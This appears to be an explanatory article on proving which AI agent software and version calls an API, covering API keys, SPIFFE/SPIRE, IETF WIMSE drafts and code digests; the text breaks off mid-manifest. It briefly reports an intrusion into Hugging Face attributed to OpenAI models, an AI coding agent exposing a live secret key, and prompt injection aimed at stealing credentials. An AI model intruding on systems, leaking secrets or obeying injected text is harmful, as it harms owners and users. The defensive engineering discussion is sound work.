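# Proving Which AI Agent Software Is Calling an API

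## What an API can learn about the program that calls it

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others, usually over a network. An AI agent is software that lets a language model choose which of these operations to call, and companies now use agents to look up orders, manage subscriptions and pay out refunds. The API's operator must decide whether to serve each call, and often knows little more than that the caller holds a valid key. The operator can learn more about the calling software in two ways. The platform that runs an agent can issue it an identity, and hardware or an operating system can certify what code it loaded, which is called attestation. It can be hard to work out whose agent did something even after the fact. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an AI agent system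 whose owner was unknown. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### One request under one key

Suppose a company runs a refund agent, version 4.2.1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that a refund is due, and sends a payments API a single HTTP request, the same kind of message that a browser sends to a website:

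```
POST /v1/refunds
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c91e0...
User-Agent: refund-agent/4.2.1

order=1042&amount=40.00
```

The string after "Bearer" is the API key, a long random value that the payments company generated once for this customer account. The key is static, meaning the agent attaches the same string to every call until somebody replaces it. Real services require no more than this. The sample request in *Authentication*, a documentation page from the payments company Stripe, sends the key as a username with an empty password and includes nothing else that identifies the caller.

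The payments API can use the key to look up an account, a list of permissions and sometimes a label. An account holder can label a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and Stripe's *API keys* gives refund processing as an example of such an agent's work. But the label belongs to the key, so if an engineer pastes the key into a test script, the script's calls arrive under the agent's label.

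The connection also has a source IP address. An outsider cannot easily fake it, because the replies go to that address, but it belongs to a network connection and not to a program. Dozens of unrelated programs in a cloud data centre may reach the internet through one gateway and share its address, and the refund agent may have a different address tomorrow. The User-Agent header gives the name and version of the calling software. Browsers have long used it, and it is not specific to AI agents. The sender writes this header, so a three-line script or a copy of the refund agent with its spending limit removed can also send "refund-agent/4.2.1".

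So the payments company knows that someone with this account's key, on a certain network, requested a 40-dollar refund. It does not know whether the request came from the refund agent or another program. If it was the refund agent, it could have been version 4.2.1, an older version with a known fault, or a copy that a developer started on a laptop and forgot about. The company also does not know about the customer with the kettle. SC Media's *Why AI agents need an identity model not just an API key* describes the same problem with an agent that handles expense reports. The logs show that the agent's service account called the expenses API, but not which user's expense led to the call.

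### Why a static key is weak evidence

In *Back to the Future*, a post on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) blog, Fisher (2026) argues that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or service with access to it can call the API. He adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Stripe staff describe a developer whose AI coding agent put a live secret key into the code of a public web page, where anyone could read it by viewing the page's source. Attackers found the key and started making calls against the developer's account, and the key they used was valid.

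The usual countermeasures limit the damage a stolen key can do, but they don't identify the program using it. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that a thief with a secret key can do anything in the account, whereas a thief with a restricted key can do only what its permissions cover. The refund agent should therefore hold a restricted key that permits only refunds. Stripe also lets account holders limit such a key to listed IP addresses, give it an expiry date and schedule its replacement. A stolen key that works only from the company's own network is much less useful to a thief, but a second program on that network with the same key still passes every check.

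Such sharing seems to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. If three agents share a key and one of them misbehaves, the payments company cannot revoke that agent's access without cutting off the other two. Some people instead give an agent their own login, which is arguably worse because, as Fisher points out, a service may then have trouble telling the agent from the human.

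*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they convey no identity, are not cryptographically tied to their holder, are usually long-lived and are hard to replace. The paper is a work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Kasselman and colleagues issued its last version in July 2026, and by September the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft.

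### What the word "agent" covers

The same draft defines an agent as a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools, services and resources until either the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. A workload is a running piece of software that can have an identity. It might be a single process or a container, which is a program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from other programs on the machine.

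In the cracked kettle case, the refund agent's code assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that calls for an order lookup. The code performs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends it to the model again. This time the model's output calls for a refund of 40 dollars, so the code builds the HTTP request, attaches the key and sends it to the payments API. The code adds the API's reply to the next prompt, and the loop ends when nothing remains to be done.

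The model never calls the payments API. It produces text, and other software acts on the text. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must have no access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker could otherwise plant instructions in the material the model reads (a prompt injection) and trick it into disclosing the credentials. The payments company deals with the *agent program*, the code around the model that builds prompts, holds credentials and sends requests. The prompt is data that this program loads or assembles. The tools are the functions and outside services it can call, including the payments API.

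Several parties have some influence over what the program does. The *user* is the person the agent works for on a given task, here the customer. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys and runs the agent, here the company. The *host* is the machine the program runs on, together with its operating system and its hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The host may well belong to a cloud provider, and the model may run in a third firm's data centre.

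Otsuka and colleagues divide identity differently. They distinguish the identity of a model (its trained weights), an agent (its system prompt, persona and permitted tools), a workload (the process now running) and a delegation (the authority that a person or organisation has granted), and they warn that conflating these leads to mismatched solutions. They use "agent" to mean a configuration, whereas Kasselman and colleagues use it to mean a running workload. Two products that offer "agent identity" may therefore identify different things, and a buyer has to ask what each one identifies.

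### Four questions in one

"Which agent is this?" can mean at least four things when the refund request arrives.

| Question | True answer in the example | What the static key reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | The company | The account holder, provided that nobody else has the key |
| Which registered deployment is it? | The live refund agent, not the test copy or the subscriptions agent | At most, the label on the key |
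| Which code and version is running? | Agent program 4.2.1, unaltered | Nothing |
| For whom does it act? | The customer with the cracked kettle | Nothing |

The operator, the deployment and the code version can vary independently. One operator can run a live deployment and a test deployment from identical code. During an update, a single deployment may run version 4.2.0 on some machines and 4.2.1 on others, all under the same name. If the agent program is open source, a stranger can run an exact copy of version 4.2.1, which would pass a check of the code even though the operator is the wrong one.

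Existing standards already separate some of these questions. In OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework, an authorization server issues tokens that grant limited access to a service. When an agent acts for a user, the token contains the agent's identifier in a field named `client_id` and the user's identifier in one named `sub`, for "subject". Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving service to consider both. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic author, covers deployments in which a platform hosts many agent instances for each customer. The platform gives each agent an opaque identifier and never reassigns it. An API can use this identifier to distinguish one agent from thousands of others, but can't learn anything from it about the agent's code because it is opaque.

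WIMSE makes a similar distinction. According to API Evangelist, a commentator's site on API standards, the group focuses on the software that makes a call rather than the user behind it, and its charter covers identity at run time but excludes static software identity and supply-chain management. The charter therefore covers naming the running refund agent, but not checking whether the file on disk really is version 4.2.1.

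Account registration identifies the operator fairly well, and OAuth can represent the user. An API has the weakest means of checking the deployment and the code, which platform-issued identities and attestation address. There is no agreement yet on how closely to link these kinds of evidence. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, how to enforce this, and whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or change with the task.

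### The cryptography behind a better answer

Anything stronger than a static key relies on a few cryptographic tools.

A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a 200-megabyte program. Changing a single bit of the program produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The company can therefore publish a short digest for version 4.2.1, and anyone with a copy of the file can check the file against it. But the payments API has no copy to check, and a caller that sends the right digest proves only that it knows the digest, which an impostor could look up.

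A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular message. The signer generates a secret private key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* has not changed since, unless someone forged the signature, which would take an unrealistic amount of computation. The signer never sends the private key, whereas a program sends its API key in full with every request, and every system that handles the decrypted request can copy it.

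A public key doesn't identify its owner. A *certificate* is a short document, signed by an authority, that pairs a public key with a name and an expiry date. Websites use certificates to prove their names to browsers. If the payments company accepts the authority's signature, it can check a caller it has never dealt with. A *signed token*, very often a JSON Web Token (JWT), is a related document that fits into an HTTP header. It lists claims, such as who issued the token, whom it describes, which API should accept it and when it expires. The issuer signs the list, so changing any claim invalidates the signature.

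That signature protects a token's contents from tampering but does not prevent theft. A *bearer token* works for whoever holds it. A static API key is the most basic kind of bearer token, but a signed token can be one too. A signed token that expires after five minutes and works at only one API is much safer, but a thief who copies it out of a log can still use it just as the refund agent would until it expires.

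*Proof of possession* guards against copied tokens. The issuer includes the caller's public key in the token, and with each request the caller uses the private key to sign something fresh, such as the request's address, the time and a number it will never reuse. The API checks the issuer's signature on the token, then uses the public key in the token to check the caller's signature. A thief who has the token but not the private key fails the second check. Fisher recommends a protocol of this type, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), and says that it can mitigate many token theft scenarios. It does not stop a thief who also copies the private key, who can then sign whatever the agent could sign. Kasselman and colleagues therefore suggest, but do not require, keeping private keys in hardware-backed or isolated storage where a machine has it.

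Suppose the refund agent does all this with a certificate in the name of "refund-agent, live". The payments company then knows that the caller controls a certain private key and that an authority once paired the matching public key with that name. Whether this shows that the caller is the live refund agent depends on what the authority checked before it signed the certificate.

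## Identities that a platform issues to the software it runs

An authority that signs a certificate for a running program needs facts about it from a source other than the program. The system that started the program can supply which machine it is on, which account it runs under and which files it came from. A platform that issues *workload identities* looks up such facts, decides which name the program is entitled to, and gives it a short-lived credential in that name. The program needs no initial password, so nobody has to write one into a configuration file.

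The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for the names and credentials that a platform issues to the software it runs, and the SPIFFE Runtime Environment (SPIRE) is software that issues them. In *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, Vega (2020) writes that internal systems at Google, Facebook and Netflix inspired both. Vega prepared the document for a security review by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software foundation.

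### Names and trust domains

A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address and has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The company might choose `spiffe://shop.example/agents/refund/live` for its refund agent. The *trust domain*, here `shop.example`, is the set of workloads whose identities one authority signs with its keys. The company picks the path, and SPIRE does not compare it with the code, so including "4.2.1" in the path would not by itself prove that the agent is running version 4.2.1.

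Vega recommends separate trust domains for environments with different security practices, such as a test lab and a live system. Test copies of the refund agent then carry credentials signed with the lab's keys, and the payments company can reject those credentials without looking at the path.

The credential is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which contains exactly one SPIFFE ID and a signature from the trust domain's authority. To check it, the payments company needs the authority's public keys, which SPIFFE calls a bundle. The company that runs `shop.example` can publish its bundle at a web address, but someone at the payments company first has to record that address for the domain. An attacker who got a different address recorded could sign credentials for every name in the domain. In July 2026, two engineers proposed to the WIMSE group a standard way to discover these addresses,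 according to the IETF minutes.

### How SPIRE decides which name to give

A SPIRE server keeps the list of names and the conditions for each, and only the server holds the signing keys. A helper process on each machine deals with the programs there. SPIRE's documentation calls this helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI, so "node daemon" is a safer name here.

SPIRE checks the machine before it checks any program on it. This step is *node attestation*. Suppose the refund agent runs on a virtual machine rented from Amazon's EC2 service. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the sequence for that case:

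1. The node daemon starts and asks Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the machine's instance identity document, which states which virtual machine this is.
2. The daemon sends the document to the SPIRE server over an encrypted connection. It recognises the server by keys that the company installed along with the daemon.
3. The server asks AWS whether the document is valid. It can also ask for further facts, such as the machine's tags or the group of machines it belongs to.
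4. The server issues the daemon a SPIFFE ID and a certificate of its own.
5. The daemon uses this certificate to fetch the *registration entries* that apply to its machine. An entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with the properties that a workload must have to receive it. SPIRE calls these properties *selectors*.
6. The daemon asks the server to sign certificates for the workloads in those entries, and stores the results.

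The server sends each machine only the entries that name its daemon's SPIFFE ID as their parent, those that match one of the machine's selectors, and the children of entries in either group. A daemon on a machine set aside for the company's website therefore never receives the refund agent's credential, which limits what an attacker gains from taking over that machine.

Outside a large cloud, the daemon needs another way to prove where it is. It can use a private key in a security chip attached to the machine, a token from a cluster manager, an older certificate, or a join token, which is a secret that the server generates and accepts once. A key that cannot leave its chip is stronger proof than a join token because it points to one particular machine, while a join token shows only that whoever installed the daemon had the token.

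The next step is *workload attestation*. When the refund agent starts, it calls the Workload API, which the node daemon offers over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The agent sends no name and no secret. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel, and plug-ins use it to look up the user account, the file path, or how a cluster manager scheduled the process. Each fact becomes a selector, and the daemon compares the selectors with the entries it holds.

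A caller receives an entry's name if every selector in the entry is among those the daemon discovered about the caller. The caller's other properties don't affect the match. An entry with one selector therefore matches every program that has that property, and adding selectors can narrow the set of qualifying programs but never widen it.

If the entry matches, the daemon gives the refund agent its certificate, the matching private key and the bundle for checking other workloads. The daemon generates the private key on the machine, so the key never crosses the network. The certificate lasts one hour by default, but the company can set a different lifetime for each identity. The daemon supplies a new key and certificate before the old certificate expires.

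Frequent renewal also removes most of the need for revocation. If the company deletes the refund agent's entry, the agent gets no further credentials and its last one soon expires. That could still take most of an hour, so in an emergency the payments company would also have to block the agent's name.

### An entry for the refund agent

Vega works through an example with a payments service that runs under Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into *pods*, puts the pods into named partitions called *namespaces*, and runs each pod under a *service account* that determines what it may do in the cluster. SPIRE issues the name `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments` only if all of these conditions hold:

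- The machine is an EC2 instance in the security group `sg-edcd9784`. (A security group is a set of firewall rules that applies to its members.)
- The pod is in the namespace `payments`.
- The pod runs under the service account `pay-svc`.
- The container started from the image with the ID `442ca9`. (An image is the package of files from which a container starts.)

SPIRE's server requests the security group information from AWS during node attestation. The node daemon collects the other facts locally, from the kernel and the kubelet, the Kubernetes component that runs on the machine. The namespace condition fails if someone starts the same image in a namespace called `test`. If someone instead starts a different program in the `payments` namespace under `pay-svc`, only the image condition prevents it from getting the identity.

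The refund agent's entry follows the same pattern. SPIRE can keep the condition on the machine in a parent entry and the conditions on the program in a child:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://shop.example/machines/refunds
Selector:   aws_iid:sg:id:sg-0a41c2d7

SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://shop.example/agents/refund/live
Parent ID:  spiffe://shop.example/machines/refunds
Selectors:  k8s:ns:refunds-live
            k8s:sa:refund-agent
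            k8s:container-image:registry.shop.example/
              refund-agent@sha256:9b1c...e07f
```

The prefix before each value shows which kind of fact the daemon must find, with `ns` for the namespace and `sa` for the service account. The last selector contains the SHA-256 digest of the image for version 4.2.1, shortened here from 64 characters. The company could have used the tag `refund-agent:4.2.1` instead, which is easier to read but weaker. A tag is a label in the image store, and anyone with write access there may be able to move it to another image.

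Including the digest in an entry makes each release more work. Version 4.2.2 of the agent has a new image digest, so it doesn't match the existing entry. Unless the company adds a second entry before the rollout, with the same SPIFFE ID and the new digest, the updated agent will start without an identity and its refunds will fail. The company then has to delete the old entry after the rollout. A release system can do all this automatically, but someone has to build and maintain that step. An entry with only the namespace and service account doesn't need to change with each release, which probably tempts many teams to leave out the digest.

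Kubernetes selectors describe a container, so they don't distinguish a program from generated code that it runs in the same container. Suppose the refund agent lets the model write small scripts and runs them in its own container. If a script calls the Workload API, the daemon will find the right namespace, service account and image, and give the script the refund agent's credential. This would break the rule that the model must have no access to credentials. To prevent this, the company can run the scripts in a separate container, or add a selector for the user account or file path of the process that is supposed to make the call.

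### What a thief gains from each credential

SPIFFE puts the same name into several kinds of document. They differ mainly in what somebody can do with a stolen copy.

An *X.509-SVID* is the same kind of certificate that websites use. The refund agent presents it when opening a connection with mutual TLS, a procedure in which both sides show certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The certificate is not secret, and a thief who copies it can't impersonate the refund agent without the private key. With both, the thief can open connections as the agent until the certificate expires.

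A *JWT-SVID* is a bearer token that the refund agent attaches to a request, and the agent needs no private key to use it. Vega therefore advises using X.509 credentials wherever possible, and tokens where a proxy or load balancer sits between the two programs. This intermediary ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own. The payments API then receives the intermediary's certificate, but a token inside the request can pass through unchanged.

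A *Workload Identity Token* (WIT), which the WIMSE group is defining, also passes through intermediaries, but it requires proof of possession, so a thief who finds one in a log cannot use it without the matching private key. The agent proves that it holds the key by signing either a separate proof token or the HTTP request itself, and the signature ties the proof to that request.

| Credential | If a thief copies what the agent sends | If a thief copies the private key too |
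|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID | Nothing usable | Can act as the agent until the certificate expires |
| JWT-SVID | Can act as the agent until the token expires, at any API that accepts the token | The agent has no key to copy |
| WIT with a signed proof | At most, can repeat the same request for a short time if the API does not check for repeats | Can act as the agent until the token expires |

If a payments API allowed one 40-dollar refund per second, a thief with the private key could send 3,600 of them, worth 144,000 dollars, before a one-hour certificate expired. Spending limits and where the key is stored therefore still matter. A short lifetime also helps only against a thief who no longer has access to the machine, because an intruder who can still run code in the agent's container can ask the node daemon for the next credential.

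SPIFFE's X.509 and JWT formats are in use, but the WIT was still a nearly final draft at the WIMSE meeting in July 2026, with comments left to address. The goal was to finish it before the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco. A participant reported at the WIMSE meeting that the SPIFFE project has adopted the format as the WIT-SVID.

### The IETF draft for AI agents

Pieter Kasselman and colleagues propose to use this machinery for AI agents as it stands. They argue that an agent is a workload that needs a name, credentials and permissions, as a web service does, and that the industry already has standards for all of these. They combine existing protocols, without defining a new one, into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Its layers, from the bottom up, are identifiers, credentials, credential provisioning, authentication and authorization. SPIFFE or WIMSE provides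 the names and credentials, and OAuth the delegated authority. Kasselman, who also co-chairs the WIMSE group, complained in June of the "illusion that everything is new" about AI, according to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

Under the draft, each agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. The identifier must stay stable while the identity lasts, so that permissions and audit records can refer to it. This rule is easy to follow for the refund agent, which runs as one deployment under one name, but harder when an agent starts others. If the refund agent launches a helper to examine the photograph of the cracked kettle, and the helper uses the refund agent's credential, the payments API cannot distinguish the two. Karthik Rampalli described this problem to the WIMSE group in July and proposed a separate record of each step of delegation. The rule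 implies that the helper, if it counts as an agent, should have its own identifier, but the platform can issue one only if the helper runs as something the platform can distinguish from the refund agent.

In the draft, Kasselman and colleagues also describe the *posture assessment* that should happen before a credential is issued. This is an evaluation of signals about the agent, its software, where it runs and what state it is in. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential and, if it does, the credential's type, lifetime, the name it contains and any other attributes. For instance, a company could give the refund agent a one-hour credential if its image digest is on the approved list, and a ten-minute one under a test name if it is not.

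The acceptable signals range from evidence produced by security hardware, through measurements of the software and records of how it was built, to Kubernetes metadata and even the operator's own assertions. The draft allows a single signal where the risk is low and suggests several independent ones where it is high. It doesn't require a particular mechanism, evidence format or verifier design. A company can therefore follow the draft whether it verifies the agent's code in hardware or relies on a deployment team's assertion.

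This part of the draft changed between versions. Version 00, from March 2026, had four authors and a separate section on attestation. In that section, Kasselman and colleagues compared attestation to the identity checks a person goes through when opening an account, and wrote that an agent likewise has to prove what it is, where it comes from and the circumstances in which it runs. A second version followed on 30 March, with an author from OpenAI. In version 02, of 1 June, Kasselman and colleagues moved the attestation section's content into the part about issuing credentials and renamed it posture assessment. An author from Okta also joined for that version. Version 03, of 6 July, clarified that the language model must have no access to the credentials.

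The new term is arguably more accurate, because version 00 already counted an operator's assertion as a form of attestation, and such an assertion is very weak evidence of what a program is. But the change also removed attestation as a layer of the model, so a reader of the later versions could more easily build a system that never examines the code.

At the WIMSE group's June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the draft but thought that it read like a shopping list of standards and that the division of labour between WIMSE and OAuth was unclear. The meeting ended without a call for adoption because the group had unfinished documents to deliver first. In July the authors asked for adoption. Several people spoke in favour, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, one of the authors. One participant opposed adoption at that stage, saying the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether "agent"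 and "workload" could be kept apart. The group had adopted the draft by 9 September, and the IETF lists `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement.

Near the end of the July meeting, someone doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether an agent with only a client ID and a secret is one. The objection has some force. An agent program always runs on some machine, so it is a workload in the abstract, but an operator who rents the agent as a finished service may have no access to that machine. Without access, the operator cannot install the node daemon that SPIRE requires, and only the company that hosts the agent can treat it as a workload in practice.

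IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, comments on the draft in *Assembly Required*. It accepts the claim but points out that an agent's risks differ from those of an ordinary service. An ordinary service makes the calls its programmers wrote, while an agent chooses its tools as it runs and often works across several organisations in one task. These differences affect what the agent should be allowed to do, but they give little reason to name it differently. The kernel can identify the refund agent's process in the same way whether or not a language model chose its next step.

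NIST has not taken a position on what an agent's identity should be bound to. It asked the public in its February concept paper. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a conference talk scheduled for 10 November 2026, reports more than 600 formal responses. The talk will cover the feedback and NIST's next steps.

### Agent identities from the cloud companies

An operator who does not want to run SPIRE can get an agent identity from a cloud company. The products differ in what evidence supports that identity.

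Google Cloud's agent identity, as introduced for its Agent Engine hosting service, is a SPIFFE ID built from the customer's organisation, the project and the hosted agent's number. Google creates the ID at deployment and backs it with a certificate. The ID is tied to the hosted agent, so it stays the same if the customer uploads a new version of the code to that agent.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID builds on the company directory, where organisations already keep their employees' accounts. An agent identity is a directory record made from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and software that can authenticate as the blueprint can obtain tokens for the agents made from it. What an agent identity proves about the caller therefore depends on the blueprint's credential. If the credential is an identity that Microsoft's cloud assigns to a running machine or service,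 the caller must be running there. If it is a stored secret, the caller needs only a copy of it, so the blueprint has the same weakness as a static API key.

In AWS's Bedrock AgentCore service, an agent identity is a named record in the customer's account. AgentCore creates a record for each agent it hosts, and customers can create records for agents that run elsewhere. A program can obtain a token for a record if it has the required AWS permission. The name is therefore tied to that permission, and the customer decides which software has it.

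None of these names contains a digest of the agent's code. A customer may carefully control which code is deployed under each name, but the name gives an outside API no evidence of that.

The payments company also needs a way to accept names that another firm's platform issues. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* describes one for platforms that host many agents. The platform has a separate signing identity, or issuer, for each customer. An agent presents a token signed by its customer's issuer to the authorization server that protects the API, and receives an access token in return. The API's owner sets up trust once for that issuer instead of for every agent.

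Some services already accept a customer's own workload credentials in exchange for theirs, which is called workload identity federation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake have guides to it, which were cited at the June meeting. The refund agent calls a model as well as the payments API, and federation could let it call the model without a static key for the provider. Justin Richer, the group's other chair, said in July that the existing implementations differ.

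### What the name proves about the software

Vega lists "every workload is continuously verified for integrity" as one of SPIRE's goals. Whether SPIRE does this depends entirely on the selectors. The table shows whether SPIRE issues the name `agents/refund/live` to each of four programs that request it, under three versions of the entry. All four programs run on machines that the company has approved.

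| Program asking for the name | Entry with namespace and service account | Entry with image digest only | Entry with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2.1, live namespace and account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy without the spending limit, live namespace and account | **Yes** | No | No |
| Version 4.2.1, test namespace | No | **Yes** | No |
| Copy without the spending limit, test namespace | No | No | No |

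If the entry lists only the namespace and the service account, SPIRE proves *placement*, meaning where in the company's systems the caller runs. It would give the same name to a copy of the refund agent with no spending limit, or to a program unrelated to refunds. In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can run them under any service account in it. The name then shows that a person or system with permission to deploy to `refunds-live` started the program, and it is only as trustworthy as those who have that permission.

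The digest also shows that the container started from a particular set of files. Checking it can keep out the altered copy and an old version with a known fault, even when an authorised employee deploys them by mistake. But the digest does not show where the container is running. If an entry required only the digest, a test copy that a developer had filled with invented orders would get the live name, and the payments API would pay out on those orders. The files in the image may also not fully determine an agent's behaviour, since the prompt and the model may come from elsewhere.

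The payments company can't tell which entry the refund agent's operator wrote. The SVID contains the SPIFFE ID but not the selectors that SPIRE matched, so the ID is the same whether the operator checked the code or only the namespace. Kasselman and colleagues allow credentials to carry attestation evidence or other attributes, but do not require it. If a credential has neither, the payments company has to ask how the operator issues its identities, and then trust the answer or audit the operator.

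Defenders of placement-based identity can reply that placement is often enough. The payments company has a contract with the refund agent's operator, who answers for what its live systems do, whatever code they run. The payments company has probably never examined version 4.2.1, so it would learn little from a digest of that code. It also would not want to update a list each time one of its thousands of customers releases a new build. It mainly needs to distinguish the live refund agent from a test copy, the subscriptions agent and an outsider with a stolen key, and placement does this. Kasselman and colleagues similarly say the choice of signals should depend on the deployment and its level of risk.

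For 40-dollar refunds from a company's own account, this reply seems right to me​‌.

The operator bears the loss if its own deployment goes wrong, and it can protect itself by putting the image digest in its entry. This argument is weaker when the API's owner relies on a property of the code itself. Suppose the payments company had reviewed version 4.2.1 and agreed to raise the refund limit from $40 to $4,000 for that version only. With a name based on placement, the higher limit would also apply to version 4.2.2, or to anything else the operator started in the same namespace, and the payments company would see no difference in the requests.

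## What counts as an agent's software and version

Before the payments company can raise the refund limit for version 4.2.1 alone, both firms need to agree on what version 4.2.1 is. The engineers who run the refund agent probably think of it as the release they tested on a certain day. An automatic check needs a more exact definition, such as a digest of the program, but a digest covers much less of an AI agent than of an ordinary compiled program.

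### Label, signature and digest

A version label such as "4.2.1" is text that a developer types into a file before a release. It is short and shows which release came later, but nothing ties it to the code. If a developer fixes a fault and forgets to change the label, two different programs are called 4.2.1. Agent Cards, the files in which some agents advertise their names and skills to other agents, have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for a card's contents, so an operator can publish any card it likes.

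A publisher can also sign a release. The signature stays valid as long as the key does, even if the release is faulty, so it identifies the publisher but not the version. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) adds that code signing ties files to a publisher before they run but does not guarantee that later outputs come from those files.

A digest identifies the exact files, but not who made them or whether they are any good.

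| | What it establishes | Who can produce a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Version label | What somebody chose to call the program | Anyone who can edit or send text |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key approved these files | Someone who steals the key, or gets the release system to sign altered files |
| Digest of the files | These files are identical to the ones behind the expected digest | Nobody can make different files that match, but anyone can quote the digest, and whoever keeps the list of expected digests can add a wrong one |

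### The layers of the refund agent

The refund agent is a Python program. The machine runs the interpreter, an executable that reads the agent's scripts and carries out their instructions. The scripts use libraries and load settings, a system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and descriptions of the available tools. The table shows which of these layers a digest covers.

| Layer | Example | Digest of the executable | Digest of the container image |
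|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | `python3` | Covers it | Covers it |
| Scripts | `refund_agent.py` | No | Covers them |
| Libraries | Code for HTTP and encryption | Only what is built into the interpreter | Covers those in the image |
| Rest of the image | Other files, default start command | No | Covers it |
| Configuration | Spending limit | No | Defaults only |
| System prompt | "Ask for a photograph..." | No | Only if it is in the image |
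| Tool definitions | Name and parameters of the refund tool | No | Only those in the image |
| Downloaded plugins | Parcel tracker fetched at start-up | No | No |
| Model | The language model that picks the next step | No | Only if its weights are in the image |

The executable's digest does so badly here because of the interpreter. Consider two commands:

```
python3 /app/refund_agent.py
python3 /tmp/no_limit.py
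```

SPIRE's `unix:sha256` selector matches the SHA-256 digest of a workload's executable file. This is a strong condition for a program compiled into a single file, because that file contains the program's own code and often most of its libraries. The refund agent runs on Python, so its selector gives the digest of `python3`, which is the same for every agent that uses that build of Python.

Linux's record of what has run has a similar gap. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) takes a digest whenever an executable or shared library is loaded into memory, according to *TPM-Attest* (2026). But an interpreter reads a script much like any other file. In a February 2025 message to the Linux integrity mailing list, Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois reported that what IMA records depends on how someone starts the script. If they pass it to the interpreter as an argument, IMA records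 only the interpreter's digest. An administrator could configure IMA to record every file that any program reads, but Wang expected this to be unmanageable and unbearably slow.

The interpreter is better placed to solve this because it handles each file when the file becomes code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes a call that lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether it may run a given file. It recommends this for Python on servers and says that libraries need the same check. However, each interpreter has to add the call. *Secure and Privacy-Aware Data Dissemination for Cloud-Based Applications* (2018) describes a stricter design in which a modified Python interpreter hashes the script before running it. The interpreter compares the result with an expected hash it received during its own attestation, so trust in the interpreter extends to one particular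 script.

A digest of the container image covers the scripts, but not changes made when the container is deployed. Kubernetes lets whoever deploys a container replace its start command, change its environment variables and add files from outside the image. Someone with deployment rights could start the genuine 4.2.1 image with the command `python3 /extra/no_limit.py`, and SPIRE's node daemon would still find the approved image digest. To prevent this, the company also needs a rule in the cluster that rejects unapproved start commands and added files.

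Settings and prompts are often plain text files, which need separate treatment. *PDRIMA* (2025) mentions one system, USIM, that measures text files that IMA does not cover. The administrator writes the policy that determines what IMA records. Intel's documentation gives an example policy that measures only the files one particular user executes, so the payments company cannot tell which layers were measured just from knowing that IMA is on.

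### One changed sentence

Suppose the system prompt contains the sentence "Ask for a photograph before refunding more than 50 dollars", and an employee changes 50 to 500.

If the prompt is a file inside the image, the edit changes the image's digest. An image consists of file-system layers, and its digest is the digest of a short document that lists the layers' digests. The new prompt changes one layer's digest, which changes the document, so `9b1c...e07f` becomes, say, `c27d...4a90`. SPIRE's entry for the refund agent no longer matches, and the edited agent gets no name until somebody approves the new digest. The interpreter's digest is unchanged, and so is the label unless the employee updates it.

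Many teams instead keep prompts in a separate service, so that support staff can improve the wording without a software release. The agent downloads the current prompt when it starts. After the same edit, the agent refunds a 400-dollar coffee machine without asking for a photograph, but the image digest is still `9b1c...e07f`, SPIRE issues the live name, and the agent passes every check at the payments company that it passed yesterday.

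The company can close this gap by writing the prompt's expected digest into the image and having the agent program refuse any other text. Each new wording then needs a new image, which defeats the purpose of the separate service. Alternatively, the image can contain a public key, and the program can accept only prompts signed with the matching private key. The image digest then implies that an authorised person approved the prompt, but does not show which prompt it was.

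In either case, the program has to hash the standing instructions before it adds the customer's message, or every request would produce a new digest.

### A manifest for the whole agent

The operator can cover every layer with a *manifest*, a list that gives a digest for each layer it can hash and a name for anything it cannot:

```
image:          sha256:9b1c...e07f
start_command:  sha256:20f7...b3c1
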